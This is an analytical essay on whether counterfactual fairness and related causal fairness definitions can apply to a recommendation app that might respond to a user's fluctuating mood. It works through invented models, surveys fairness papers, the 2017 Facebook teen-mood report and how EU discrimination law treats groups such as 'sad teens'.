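Suppose $b$ is −€0.20 and $c$ is €0.30, so that a ten-point drop in mood adds €2 to spending and a ten-point rise in agitation adds €3. A distressing film that lowers mood by 20 points and raises agitation by 10 adds €7. A melancholy film that also lowers mood by 20 points but lowers agitation by 10 adds only €1. A researcher who attributed the whole change to mood would conclude that a ten-point drop in mood adds €3.50 after the distressing film but €0.50 after the melancholy one.

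Dong argues that a fat-handed intervention can still be useful if researchers can estimate its side effects and remove them. In this example they can, because the two films give two equations with two unknowns:

$$-20b + 10c = 7, \qquad -20b - 10c = 1.$$

Solving them recovers the true values of $b$ and $c$, provided that agitation is the only side effect and the researcher has measured it correctly. Eronen doubts that psychologists can usually establish this, because measurement problems make it hard to find out what an intervention did. Chester and Lasko reviewed how psychologists check their manipulations and found that most are either not validated or compared only with measures that should change. Such a check can confirm that a film made people sadder, but not that it left their anger unchanged. Dong also suspects that interventions that depart from the ideal in two or more ways will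 seldom be good enough, and a film that is both soft and fat-handed departs from it in two.

Eronen's remaining objection is that random assignment balances other influences on behaviour between groups but doesn't hold them fixed for any one person. Eronen (2018), in an earlier version of the argument, concludes that findings about groups don't justify claims about causes in an individual. For example, if a low mood adds €5 to spending for half of the app's users and subtracts €5 for the other half, the average effect is zero, which is wrong for every user. Rohrer and Murayama (2023) point out that a person is either talkative or not on a given day, so researchers can never observe both outcomes for that person on that day.

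Counterfactuals about mood are easier to test than those about race, because a researcher could randomise films for Ana over many evenings and estimate her own average response. That wouldn't reveal what would have happened on Tuesday, but nobody can observe whether a headache would have gone away without a tablet either, and that question still makes sense. Side effects, poor measurement and differences between people make counterfactuals about mood hard to verify, but they don't make them meaningless. Their meaning may be unclear, however, if "low mood" covers several different states.

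### One number, several low moods

Total cholesterol is Dong's example of a variable that combines things with different effects. In a hypothetical trial, diet keeps total cholesterol high in one group and medium in another, and the medium group has 20% less heart disease. The two major components of total cholesterol are LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. A medium total can mean medium amounts of both, or a lot of LDL and little HDL. "Set total cholesterol to medium" therefore describes several interventions with different consequences, and it would still be ambiguous if none of them had side effects.

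"Set Ana's mood to 30" is ambiguous in the same way, because she could give the same slider rating after a bereavement, after a sad film, or when she is merely bored. After a bereavement, she might put her phone away, or open the app only to order flowers. Sadness about fictional characters may fade within the hour. If she is bored, she might scroll through everything in the app.

The average effect of a low mood then depends on why people are low. Suppose grief lowers impulse spending by €5 and boredom raises it by €4. If grief accounts for one in ten low evenings and boredom for the rest, low moods raise spending by €3.10 on average. If each accounts for half, low moods lower spending by €0.50 on average. An experiment that used sad films to lower people's mood would not estimate either figure, because the films, rather than grief or boredom, would be the cause of the low mood.

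For cholesterol, researchers can solve the problem by studying LDL and HDL separately. It is less clear how to divide low moods. In the later paper on measurement, Eronen argues that factor analysis, the usual statistical method for dividing a psychological concept into components, can't determine how many components a concept has, because different causal structures can fit the same data equally well.

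The division may not need to be perfect, though. Dong notes that broad variables are often easier to measure and reveal more general patterns, so some variation within them can be acceptable. Whether a variable is too broad also depends on the outcome. Total cholesterol may be a poor choice for studying heart disease but an acceptable one for studying something else. Here the outcome is what the app shows Ana, which can depend only on behaviour it records. If grief and boredom both make her scroll slowly and her log is otherwise the same, the app treats them identically and the ambiguity does no harm. If grief also makes her search for funeral flowers, the two moods lead to different feeds, and "a low mood" is too vague.

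Withholding the mood has made the counterfactual about it less clear. When the app still had its slider, an engineer could change the number in the mood field from 30 to 70, run the model again and compare the results, without having to decide what a mood of 70 would have been like. Since the company deleted the field, mood can affect the feed only through behaviour, so the engineer would have to know how Ana would have behaved in a better mood.

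Adding detail can often make a counterfactual about mood clearer. "Had Ana not received bad news at six o'clock" is much more specific than "had her mood been 70". This works poorly for race, because people disagree about which details belong to it.

### Asking how the mood could have been different

An auditor can ask what earlier conditions would have produced a different mood, rather than changing the mood directly. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2024) applies this approach, known as backtracking counterfactuals, to fairness. An ordinary, interventional counterfactual keeps the starting conditions and overrides the mechanism that normally determines a variable. A backtracking counterfactual changes the starting conditions and leaves every mechanism intact, so it doesn't need the assumption of modularity.

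Bynum and colleagues use this approach to keep a protected attribute such as race fixed and ask what else would have explained a different decision. In their simplest example, an employer offers a job to everybody in the majority group, but only to qualified people in the minority. The researchers describe a person's opportunity as the probability distribution of the qualifications with which that person could have got a given outcome. One of their criteria requires this distribution to match the whole population's.

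The criterion can disagree with the interventional definition. Bynum and colleagues tested several predictors on data about law students, including one built to satisfy ordinary counterfactual fairness. When they counted entrance exam scores as part of a student's opportunity, every predictor failed the criterion. Even one that made random predictions failed, because random predictions don't remove an existing imbalance in scores between groups.

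The approach also works for a bad evening. Suppose the app shows ordinary offers to anyone who is in a good mood or has bought something that week, and pressure offers to everyone else. When Ana is in a good mood, she gets ordinary offers whether or not she has bought anything, but when her mood is low, she gets them only if she has. An auditor can describe this disadvantage without imagining any change in her mood.

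However, the method requires the auditor to decide which of Ana's characteristics she could have changed. Bynum and colleagues call these mutable and treat the others as immutable. Age is clearly immutable, but a mood is hard to classify. Ana couldn't have chosen to be cheerful at nine o'clock, but she could have gone for a run at eight, which might have improved her mood.

An auditor can also use backtracking to vary the mood itself. This suits mood better than race, because a different race might require different ancestors, while a better mood on Tuesday may require only a good night's sleep. The auditor must also specify how the mood improved, which removes some of the ambiguity in "set her mood to 70". But the earlier conditions may affect the feed in ways other than through her mood.

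For example, let $S$ be how well Ana slept and $N$ how good the day's news was, with 0 as the average for both. Suppose her mood and the app's pressure score, which determines how many pressure offers she sees, are

$$M = S + N, \qquad P = -M - S.$$

Sleep appears in the second equation because tiredness makes her scroll slowly whatever her mood. On Tuesday, sleep and news were both at −1, so her mood was −2 and the pressure score was 3. The table shows what the score would have been if her mood had been average, at 0.

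| How the mood becomes average | Sleep | News | Pressure score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention on the mood alone | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Better news | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Better sleep | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Somewhat better sleep and news | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The intervention lowers the score by 2, which is the app's response to mood. Backtracking lowers it by anywhere from 2 to 4, because better sleep also makes Ana less tired. The larger figures would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the app responds to mood, but the interventional answer leaves out the effect of tiredness, which matters if Ana wants to know how much worse the app treated her because she had slept badly.

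To get a single answer, the auditor has to specify how plausible each alternative is. Bynum and colleagues do this with a probability distribution $P_B(U^* \mid U)$, where $U$ is the actual starting conditions and $U^*$ the alternative ones. If small changes are treated as more likely than large ones, by the same rule for sleep and news, the last row of the table gives the average result. If sleep can't change, the second row gives it.

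Kasirzadeh and Smart raise a similar problem for every method that compares the actual world with the most similar alternatives. They discuss the claim that there would have been a nuclear holocaust if Nixon had pressed the button. The claim sounds plausible, even though a world after a nuclear holocaust is hardly similar to ours. Somebody has to decide which similarities count, and people with different points of view may decide differently. An auditor who uses backtracking still has to make that choice, but also has to state it.

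The starting conditions can also include the app's own earlier recommendations. If Ana spent half an hour watching sad videos before nine o'clock, her mood might have been better had the app shown her something else, even with the same sleep and the same news. An auditor who keeps the earlier feed fixed rules out this way her mood could have differed, while one who lets it vary is comparing two histories of the app as well as two moods.

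## Counterfactual fairness worked through for a mood

Even if everyone agreed on what it would mean for Ana's mood to have been one point lower on Tuesday evening, an auditor could not get a single answer to whether the app meets counterfactual fairness. The result would depend on which of her moods the auditor changed, because Ana has a new mood every evening. Kusner and colleagues wrote the definition with attributes such as race in mind, which have one value per person.

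### The definition and its three steps

The definition needs a causal model, which has an equation for each observed variable. The equation states how the variable depends on its causes, including background variables $U$ that nobody observes. As before, $A$ is the protected attribute and $X$ is everything else on record. Take a person whose attribute is $a$ and whose other data are $x$. Let $\hat Y_a$ be the prediction about her as she is, and $\hat Y_{a'}$ the prediction about her if her attribute had been $a'$ and everything it doesn't affect had stayed the same. Kusner and colleagues call the predictor counterfactually fair if, given her record, both predictions have the same distribution:

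$$\Pr(\hat Y_{a'}=y \mid x, a) \;=\; \Pr(\hat Y_a=y \mid x, a).$$

This must hold for every person, every prediction $y$ and every alternative value $a'$. To work out $\hat Y_{a'}$, they use a procedure from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

1. *Abduction.* Use the person's record to infer her background variables.
2. *Action.* Replace the equation for the attribute with the new value.
3. *Prediction.* Keep the inferred background variables and recalculate everything the attribute affects.

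Karvanen, Tikka and Vihola (2023), in *Simulating counterfactuals*, point out that these steps require the full causal model, including every equation and the distribution of every background variable. Nobody can fully verify such a model. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that even after experiments on every variable, infinitely many sets of equations would fit the results.

Most of this work is unnecessary if a predictor uses only non-descendants of the protected attribute, which are variables the attribute doesn't affect, either directly or through other variables. Kusner and colleagues prove in Lemma 1 of their paper that such a predictor is counterfactually fair. Changing the attribute doesn't change its non-descendants, so the prediction stays the same. A predictor that uses descendants can also be fair, but only if the attribute's influence cancels out, as it did in the car insurer's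 model once the model included race.

For race, the shortcut seldom helps. *Fairness Through Causal Awareness* (2018) notes that people acquire many protected attributes at conception, so everything on record about a person comes later and could be an effect of those attributes. Kusner and colleagues predicted first-year grades from a survey of 21,790 US law students. They judged that race and sex affected both the entrance exam scores and the earlier grades, so they could not safely use any observed input directly. They built one predictor from an inferred variable they called "knowledge", and another from the part of each input that race and sex did not explain.

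| Predictor | Typical error in the predicted grade |
|---|---|
| All inputs, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| Race and sex removed | 0.894 |
| Unexplained parts of the scores | 0.918 |
| Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

The last two predictors are counterfactually fair if their causal models are right, but they are slightly less accurate. The predictor that follows fairness through unawareness was not counterfactually fair, because its predictions changed when Kusner and colleagues changed students' race in the causal model, though less than those of the predictor with all inputs.

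### Three answers for one evening

A causal model for a mood has to extend over time. Ana's previous mood, the app's previous recommendations and events in her life affect her mood tonight. Her mood affects how she scrolls, and the app uses her scrolling from tonight and the last session to decide what to show. What it shows affects her next mood.

Let $M_t$ be her mood at session $t$, $B_t$ her behaviour (lower for slower scrolling) and $R_t$ the emotional tone of what the app then shows. Zero is average for all three. Suppose that

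$$B_t = M_t + n_t, \qquad R_t = 0.4B_t + 0.3B_{t-1}, \qquad M_t = 0.5M_{t-1} + 0.2R_{t-1} + E_t,$$

where $n_t$ is noise in her behaviour and $E_t$ stands for events. These equations are invented, and Kusner and colleagues do not discuss moods. Real recommendations probably affect moods less than the 0.2 assumed here.

Suppose Ana's mood on Tuesday is average, but she scrolls slowly because she is holding a baby, so $B_t = -0.5$. Her scrolling last session was also $-0.5$. The app therefore shows content with a tone of $0.4 \times (-0.5) + 0.3 \times (-0.5) = -0.35$. To find out what it would have shown if her mood had been 1 lower, the auditor first infers that the noise was $-0.5$, the effect of the baby, and then sets the mood to $-1$. With the same baby, Ana's scrolling falls to $-1.5$ and the tone to $0.4 \times (-1.5) + 0.3 \times (-0.5) = -0.75$. The recommendation changes by $-0.4$,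 so the app is not counterfactually fair.

But the auditor could also have changed Ana's mood at the last session, or both moods:

| What the auditor changes | Change in tonight's recommendation |
|---|---|
| Tonight's mood is 1 lower | −0.40 |
| Last session's mood is 1 lower, and its effects follow | −0.53 |
| Both moods are 1 lower | −0.70 |

The middle figure combines three routes from last session's mood to tonight's feed. The app still uses last session's scrolling, which contributes $-0.3$. Half of the low mood carries over to tonight and slows tonight's scrolling, which contributes $0.4 \times (-0.5) = -0.2$. The low mood also led the app to show gloomier content last session, which lowered tonight's mood a little further. This adds $0.4 \times 0.2 \times (-0.4) = -0.032$.

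All three answers are correct, but each addresses a different complaint. If Ana suspects that the app exploited how she felt tonight, the relevant figure is $-0.40$. If she has been low for days, $-0.70$ better measures how that changed her feed. A bank's auditor doesn't have to choose, because she imagines an applicant with a different race throughout life. But *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning* (2022) argues that an auditor should always state when the change happens, even for race. It dates the change to the moment when the decision-maker perceives the attribute, so everything before that moment counts as unaffected. An app without a mood field never registers a mood as such, so the auditor has to pick the date.

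Research on repeated decisions doesn't settle which date to use. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) extend counterfactual fairness to systems that make repeated decisions about the same person in *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing*. They studied a 12-week programme for people at risk of harm from opioids. Each week, software assigned every patient a short automated call, a longer recorded call or 20 minutes with a counsellor, based partly on how much pain the patient reported. Earlier research found that Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions despite being more sensitive to pain, so the software might give them less time with counsellors even without data on ethnicity. In simulations, withholding the attribute left decisions very unfair. A method that estimated each person's counterfactual history made them much fairer but produced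 somewhat worse results.

Their attribute never changes over time, and their counterfactual gives it a different value while keeping all the system's past decisions the same. Applied to last session's mood, that rule would give a fourth answer, $-0.50$, because it removes the route through the app's previous recommendation. The difference is small here, but the removed route is the only one of the three in which the app itself made Ana's mood worse. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also covers sequences of decisions, and its example attributes are race, gender and education level.

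### Passing the test with older data

An app can meet the definition for tonight's mood without doing much to stop its feed from following that mood. Suppose the company stops using tonight's scrolling and gives all the weight to last session's:

$$R_t = 0.7B_{t-1}.$$

Tonight's mood can't affect how Ana scrolled last session, so this feed uses only non-descendants of tonight's mood and is counterfactually fair by Lemma 1. But moods persist, so last session's scrolling carries information about tonight's mood. With this feed, the correlation between moods at successive sessions is 0.58, so sessions with a mood 1 point lower get content that is $0.7 \times 0.58$, or about 0.41 points, gloomier on average. In the original feed, the same difference is about 0.61 points if behaviour varies as much from noise as from mood. The new feed thus keeps two thirds of the association between mood and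 content despite being counterfactually fair.

Kusner and colleagues write that the simplest way to satisfy their definition is to use only observed variables that the protected attribute does not causally affect (its non-descendants), but they warn that many problems have few or none. This loophole hardly exists for race, but every record from before tonight qualifies when the attribute is tonight's mood.

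How much this matters depends on how long the mood lasts. The three-hour delay proposed earlier also relies on old behaviour, but it hides only moods that fade within hours. An app could use last year's records to find people who are generally gloomy, show them pressure offers every night, and still be counterfactually fair with respect to tonight's mood.

### Protecting all of a person's moods

One remedy is to protect every mood Ana has had, not just tonight's. The feed based on last session's scrolling then fails, because its tone falls by 0.7 if both moods are 1 lower. But Lemma 1 leaves the company with very few inputs, because past moods may have affected what Ana searched for, when she opened the app, which videos she finished and whether she bought running shoes. The company could still use her date of birth, the season and what it has in stock, but almost none of the behavioural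 data that makes the feed personal.

Using descendants is still possible if the company can cancel the influence of mood. In the invented model, the feed

$$R_t = 0.4(B_t - M_t) + 0.3(B_{t-1} - M_{t-1})$$

responds only to the noise in Ana's behaviour, such as the baby, so it is counterfactually fair however the auditor changes her moods. However, it needs her mood at both sessions. The company can't calculate it after removing the slider, just as the insurer couldn't correct for race after removing race from its model. A practical version would also need to know how strongly each person's mood affects each kind of behaviour.

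The definition also rules out effects too small to notice. In the original feed, lowering Ana's mood ten sessions ago by 1 still changes tonight's recommendation by about 0.01, but the definition requires the change to be exactly zero. Kusner and colleagues leave approximate versions to other work. A limit on the size of the effect would suit moods better than an exact rule, because it would let an app keep old purchases while restricting its response to recent scrolling. The limit would also have to cover the combined effect of many past moods, since small effects over a long run of sessions can add up to the app's response to a person's usual mood.

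### The causes of a mood

The feed based on last session's scrolling satisfies the definition because that scrolling came before tonight's mood. A lender could satisfy it in the same way by ignoring an applicant's race but using her mother's, which is a cause of the applicant's race and therefore not a descendant of it. Kusner and colleagues argue that the mistake in such a case is the choice of protected attributes. They "typically" expect the set to be closed under ancestry, so that it also includes the causes of every attribute in it.

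Ancestral closure is a guideline, not part of the definition of counterfactual fairness. Silva (2024), a co-author of the original paper, says in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that it was never a fundamental property. Silva explains that the passage on it was added after a discussion with reviewers and that its wording caused confusion. The definition allows a predictor to use causes of a protected attribute, and people have to judge whether to protect those causes too.

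For race, closure adds the race of the person's parents and grandparents. For tonight's mood, it adds earlier moods, events in Ana's life, the app's past recommendations and the past scrolling that helped determine them. Following the guideline fully would have absurd results. If having a baby were a protected event, the feed would have to be the same whether or not she had one, so the app couldn't respond when she searched for nappies. If past recommendations were protected, tonight's feed couldn't depend on them, so the app couldn't skip videos she had just watched.

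The causes of a mood also make its effects harder to estimate. In one argument, Kusner and colleagues assume that the protected attribute and the outcome are unconfounded (have no common cause), "as expected for demographic attributes". *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) gives a reason to expect this of biological sex. Chance assigns sex at birth, much as in an experiment, so researchers can estimate its effects by comparing the two groups.

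Chance doesn't assign moods in this way. Losing a job, as in the earlier example, can affect both a user's mood and her searches. The app can also confound the comparison, because last session's scrolling affects tonight's feed directly and tonight's mood through the previous feed. Comparing sessions in the original feed gives a difference of 0.61 per point of mood, although changing tonight's mood changes the feed by only 0.40. Part of this gap comes from last session's scrolling and the rest from last session's mood. In this simple model, the auditor could recover the 0.40 by comparing sessions with the same previous scrolling, which the company has on record. In reality, she would also have to account for events that nobody recorded.

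Assuming that the attribute has no causes can make counterfactual fairness much easier to achieve. Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, study models in which the direction of some arrows is unknown. They show that if the protected attribute has no ancestors, and there are no confounders or selection bias, a company can achieve counterfactual fairness as if it knew the whole diagram. Under these conditions, anything associated with the attribute must normally be one of its effects. A variable associated with a mood may be an effect, a cause or neither, so the association doesn't show whether Lemma 1 allows the company to use it.

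### Whether the definition reduces to demographic parity

Demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group. It needs no causal model, so it is much easier to test than counterfactual fairness. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the two are basically equivalent.

Their argument that counterfactual fairness implies parity depends on the attribute having no causes. They observe that it has none in any causal model they know of in this literature, and infer that people's background variables are independent of the attribute. A counterfactually fair predictor uses only those background variables, so its predictions are independent of the attribute too. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the same result for the Berkeley example, assuming no confounding. Silva accepts the implication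 for the simplest causal models, but shows that parity need not follow if the predictor can use variables that precede the attribute.

The feed based on last session's scrolling, for example, is counterfactually fair for tonight's mood, but people in lower moods get gloomier content on average. The company could restore parity by adding a correction for tonight's mood, if it still recorded moods. The correction is $-0.35M_t$, because successive moods have a correlation of 0.5 once the feed is unrelated to mood, and $0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.35$. If all the variables follow bell curves, the feed's tone then has the same distribution at every level of mood. But the feed is no longer counterfactually fair, because if Ana's mood tonight had been 1 lower, last session's scrolling would have been the same and the correction would have made her content more cheerful.

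| Feed | Change if tonight's mood were 1 lower | Average difference in sessions with a mood 1 lower |
|---|---|---|
| $0.4B_t + 0.3B_{t-1}$ | −0.40 | −0.61 |
| $0.7B_{t-1}$ | 0 | −0.41 |
| $0.7B_{t-1} - 0.35M_t$ | +0.35 | 0 |

Counterfactual fairness requires a zero in the middle column, and parity requires a zero in the last column. The table also shows why a standard method can fail for moods. In *Counterfactual Fairness Through Transforming Data Orthogonal to Bias*, Chen and Zhu (2024) consider protected variables that, like a mood rating, can take any value on a scale. They prove that if the variables are jointly normal, removing every correlation between the protected variable and the other data makes predictions counterfactually fair. In their model, no other recorded variable affects the protected one. The correction in the last row removes the correlation in the same way, but it breaks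 counterfactual fairness because earlier scrolling and tonight's mood have common causes.

Rosenblatt and Witter also argue in the other direction, that a company can turn any predictor that satisfies parity into a counterfactually fair one. Their proof treats the prediction itself as the person's background variable, which is independent of the attribute because parity holds. Silva objects that calling the prediction a background variable doesn't make it a cause of anything. Suppose low moods make half of the app's users scroll faster and the other half slower, so that the distribution of scrolling speeds is the same in every mood. A feed based on speed then satisfies parity, yet every user would have seen something different in another mood. Silva's objection seems right, since relabelling the prediction doesn't change what those users would have seen.

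The two papers also disagree about how to test the original proposal fairly. In their experiments, Rosenblatt and Witter use a model that merely omits the protected attributes in place of one that uses only non-descendants, because non-descendants are rare in practice. Silva calls the two approaches opposites, since Kusner and colleagues developed counterfactual fairness partly to show why omission is inadequate.

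The app's users each appear in the data in many moods, so if they reported them, an auditor could detect effects in opposite directions that cancel out. For example, the auditor could find that Ana tends to scroll faster on her low evenings and Ben slower, even though the averages for all users show no difference. Nobody can observe this kind of cancellation for race, because each person appears in the data with only one race.

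### Deciding which routes are unfair

Some effects of a mood on the feed seem harmless. If Ana feels low and searches for comforting recipes, the app should show her recipes. Path-specific fairness allows for this by counting only the effects that reach the prediction through unfair routes. Kusner and colleagues illustrate it with Berkeley admissions. They judge it acceptable for an applicant's sex to affect her chance of admission through her choice of course, because she controls that choice. A direct effect of sex on admission would be discrimination. An auditor can test for it by changing the applicant's sex while keeping her choice of course the same.

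Karvanen and colleagues use a similar definition that holds fixed everything that directly affects the outcome except the protected attribute. In recruitment, imagining the applicant as a different gender could mean changing her first name but not her education, because education affects how well she would do the job.

Suppose 0.25 of the app's 0.40 response to tonight's mood comes from what people search for and 0.15 from how fast they scroll. If the auditor accepts the route through searches, only the 0.15 counts, and the company can remove it by no longer using scrolling speed. If she also accepts the route from past moods through past purchases, the company can keep the data it needs to run a shop, which avoids the worst problem with protecting every mood.

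It also requires the auditor to make many judgements. The same search for "how to get over a breakup" could lead the app to suggest a book or to show a countdown timer, and she might accept one but not the other. Routes multiply over time. In the invented model, three routes lead from last session's mood to tonight's feed, seven from the mood two sessions ago and 8,119 from the mood ten sessions ago. That is too many to assess one by one, so the auditor needs a general rule, such as "any route through scrolling speed is unfair".

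Even a clear rule is hard to apply in a feedback loop. Suppose Ana scrolls slowly, the app responds with sad videos, and they lower her mood until she searches for something sad. The search is an acceptable input, but the app's response to her scrolling partly caused it. To remove only that influence, the company would have to know how strongly its videos affected her mood.

Existing methods offer limited help with this. *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) extends path-specific fairness to repeated decisions, and would let a bank use income even if race affected it. But the method changes the attribute only through the starting conditions, which works for race but would cover only the first mood in a sequence. *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* (2026), which separates direct and indirect effects from associations due to confounding, notes that causal research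 on fairness has studied few settings that change over time.

Karvanen and colleagues suggest that when nobody knows the true causal model, an auditor should test the system under several reasonable ones. A failure under any of them shows that the system is not fair in general. Her models could differ in how long moods last and how strongly videos affect them. The invented app would fail under all of these models, because it responds to tonight's scrolling. A pass would be less informative, since she might have left out the model that fits real users.

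### Effects of a recommendation on somebody who is low

An auditor could also ask what a recommendation does to Ana in her actual mood, instead of what the app would have shown her in another mood. The auditor then imagines a different recommendation, which the company controls, and doesn't have to decide how Ana's mood could have been different. Confounding is also easier to deal with. Wang and colleagues point out that in the opioid programme, the software chose each action using only recorded information, so nothing unrecorded could have influenced both the choice and its result. The company likewise has a record of everything that influenced its recommendations, although it doesn't know everything that influenced Ana's mood. It could also choose some recommendations at random, as in the micro-randomised trials.

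Suppose a trial finds that a gloomy video lowers the next mood by 0.1 points for people in an average mood but by 0.3 for people 1 point below average. The company could decide not to show anything that lowers a user's mood by more than 0.2. Ana would then see the video on an average evening but not on a low one. This feed responds to her mood, so it fails counterfactual fairness, but the response protects her. A feed that shows everybody the same gloomy videos makes her feel worse, yet it passes every version of the definition because nothing about Ana affects it.

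The trial has to record each user's mood before the recommendation. Silva explains that comparing two treatments among people who ended up in the same state means comparing different kinds of people. Among users who are low after a gloomy video, some are low because of it, while users who are equally low after a cheerful video were probably worse off to begin with. Comparing their later purchases would mix the effect of the videos with the differences between the two groups.

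This approach needs mood reports from at least some users, and somebody must decide which effects count as harm. It also can't show whether the company is keeping its promise that mood plays no part in the feed, because an app could respond strongly to Ana's mood without harming her.

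## What is wrong with acting on a mood, and what the law protects

A company withholds race from a model to stop it from treating one group of people worse than another. The purpose of withholding a mood is less obvious, because responding to the mood can be the service itself. Someone who wants calming music after a bad day is glad if the app detects her mood. If the app responds to her mood by showing her a countdown timer, she has a complaint, but not about being treated differently from other people.

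### Unequal standing and exploitation

Legal scholars and philosophers disagree about why discrimination is wrong. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (Wachter, 2022) surveys their answers. Deborah Hellman thinks discrimination is wrong when it demeans people and the discriminator has the power to put them down. Tarunabh Khaitan thinks discrimination law exists to reduce pervasive, lasting and substantial disadvantages that fall on some groups more than others. On both accounts, the wrong depends on a group's standing in society. For example, a bank that refuses loans to members of a minority adds to the disadvantages they already face from employers and landlords.

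The complaint about the countdown timer is closer to exploitation, which means using someone's weakened position to gain at her expense. The complaint may also involve manipulation. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) describe manipulation as mostly covert influence that leads people to decisions they might not have made if they had been fully aware of it.

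Exploitation doesn't require unequal treatment of different people. Suppose an app finds each user's ten worst evenings of the year and shows one pressure offer on each. Everybody gets ten offers, so no person or group gets more than another, yet the app has pressed all of them when they were least able to resist. A music app that plays calming songs only to people who feel low treats users very differently, and few of them would object. An auditor who compared what each person saw on low days and on other days would find a large gap for both apps, and so couldn't use the gap to tell which one is exploiting people.

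The two kinds of wrong can still occur together. If the app targets people whose *usual* mood is low, it singles out a lasting group, some of whom have depression. Insurers and employers may treat these people similarly, so the accounts of Hellman and Khaitan begin to apply. Those accounts apply much less easily to a person whose mood is low only tonight.

Some theories of discrimination do not depend on groups in this way. Benjamin Eidelson holds that discrimination is wrong when it fails to respect somebody as an individual, which can happen whatever characteristic the discriminator reacts to, even a favourite colour. On his view, an app could wrong Ana by treating her low mood merely as an opportunity to sell. But the wrong would then lie in how the app treats Ana herself, so this objection is close to the complaint about exploitation.

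### The same detector used in two ways

Hasan and Bunescu mention several benefits of matching recommendations to feelings. A lonely person might find a supportive online community, and an online shop might increase customers' intention to buy. Both uses could rely on the same inference about the same person.

The mood detector in the audit example flagged 280 of 1,000 occasions, including 120 of the 200 low-mood ones. Suppose the app shows 140 pressure offers in total and can choose which occasions get them.

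| What the app does | Pressure offers that reach people in a low mood |
|---|---|
| Ignores the detector | 28 |
| Shows offers only on flagged occasions | 60 |
| Shows offers only on unflagged occasions | 16 |

Withholding the mood reduces the number from 60 to 28 if the company would have used it to sell. If the company would have used it to protect people, withholding it raises the number from 16 to 28, because a system that can't detect distress can't hold back offers from distressed people.

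The choice therefore depends on how likely the company is to use the detector for selling. Let $L$ mean that an occasion is low, $F$ that the detector flags it, and $\varphi$ the share of occasions it flags. Then

$$P(L) = \varphi\,P(L \mid F) + (1-\varphi)\,P(L \mid \text{not } F).$$

An app that ignores the detector places a share $P(L)$ of its offers on low occasions. The selling app's share is $P(L \mid F)$, and the protective app's is $P(L \mid \text{not } F)$. If the chance that the company sells with the detector is $q$, the expected share is $q\,P(L \mid F) + (1-q)\,P(L \mid \text{not } F)$. This equals $P(L)$ when $q = \varphi$. Withholding the mood therefore protects people better whenever $q$ is above $\varphi$, which is 28% here. (If the protective app cancels offers instead of moving them to other occasions, only 11 reach people in a low mood, and the threshold rises to about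 34%.)

However, a better option for pressure offers is available to the company, which could stop showing them to anybody and so bring the number to zero without a detector. Withholding the mood is the wrong remedy mainly for things that are good for most people and harmful to some. Suppose a sad film is worth 1 point to somebody in an ordinary mood and $-3$ points to somebody in a low mood. Showing it on all 1,000 occasions gives $800 - 600 = 200$ points. Showing it only on the 720 unflagged occasions, of which 80 are low, gives $640 - 240 = 400$. The app then does twice as much good, although the detector misses 40% of the low occasions.

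The usual reply is that a detector built for protection can be used for selling. The European Commission gives the example of a system that uses emotion recognition to support people with mental disabilities in daily life, but also manipulates them into buying products that promise unrealistic mental health benefits. In the shopping app, an engineer would only have to reverse the rule that decides which occasions get offers. The company has a reason to do this if people spend more when they feel low.

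A company could promise that the detector will only remove items from the feed, never add or promote them. This helps, but the company could still steer users toward expensive shoes by removing the cheap ones. The promise does make cheating easier to catch, because an auditor could use the company's logs to check that the sessions the detector flagged contained no more pressure offers than the rest. However, this approach requires keeping a working mood detector, which is a privacy risk. Withholding the mood seems the safer choice for a company that earns most of its money from impulse purchases, but it could easily do more harm than good in a meditation app with a fixed subscription.

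### The Facebook document on teenagers' moods

In May 2017, *The Australian* reported on a leaked document by Facebook staff in Australia. According to the newspaper, the document described how the company could use posts, photos and other activity to work out when users as young as 14 felt stressed, anxious or like a failure. The newspaper presented this as information that could help advertisers reach young people when they needed a confidence boost.

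Facebook called the article misleading. It said it offered no tools for targeting people by their emotional state, and that a researcher had done the analysis to help marketers understand how people express themselves on Facebook. It also said the data were anonymous and aggregated, and that nobody had used them to target advertisements. Facebook admitted that the research had not gone through its usual review process.

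The leak and Facebook's reply are consistent. The newspaper reported that Facebook could detect moods, and Facebook denied using that ability for targeting. The public evidence does not show that any advertiser reached a teenager because she felt like a failure.

But advertisers can exploit moods using only aggregated data. If the data showed that teenagers feel worst on Sunday evenings, an advertiser could buy advertising time then and reach many of them in a low mood, without information about any particular teenager. Facebook's assurance that the data were anonymous addresses privacy, but doesn't rule out this use.

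### Whether discrimination law could cover "sad teens"

One of Wachter's main examples of what she calls algorithmic groups is "sad teens", for which she cites press coverage of the Facebook case. Others are dog owners, video gamers, and people who share a pattern of clicks that has no name. Companies use such groups to decide which advertisements to show, what prices to charge and who gets a loan. Discrimination law protects these groups only if they correspond closely enough to a protected characteristic, such as ethnicity or sex.

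The European Court of Justice has been reluctant to extend the list of protected characteristics. Wachter describes cases in which it declined to add obesity or chronic sickness in their own right. In another case, a man had lost out because of his age and sexual orientation together, and the court refused to recognise the combination. Since the court won't add chronic sickness, it is unlikely to add a passing mood.

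Wachter then asks whether algorithmic groups meet the tests that scholars use to explain which groups deserve protection. A low mood does poorly on most of them:

- *Immutability and choice.* The law tends to protect characteristics that people can't change, such as ethnicity, or that they shouldn't have to change, such as religion. A low mood changes by itself, and nobody chooses it as part of who they are.
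- *Stigma and lasting disadvantage.* Scholars look for a history of oppression, or at least for a serious disadvantage that follows people through several parts of life. Wachter points out that people may belong to an algorithmic group only briefly, so the membership doesn't follow them from school to work as gender does.
- *Social salience.* A group is socially salient if belonging to it affects how people treat one another in many settings. "Teenagers" are such a group. "People who were sad between nine and ten on Tuesday" are not.

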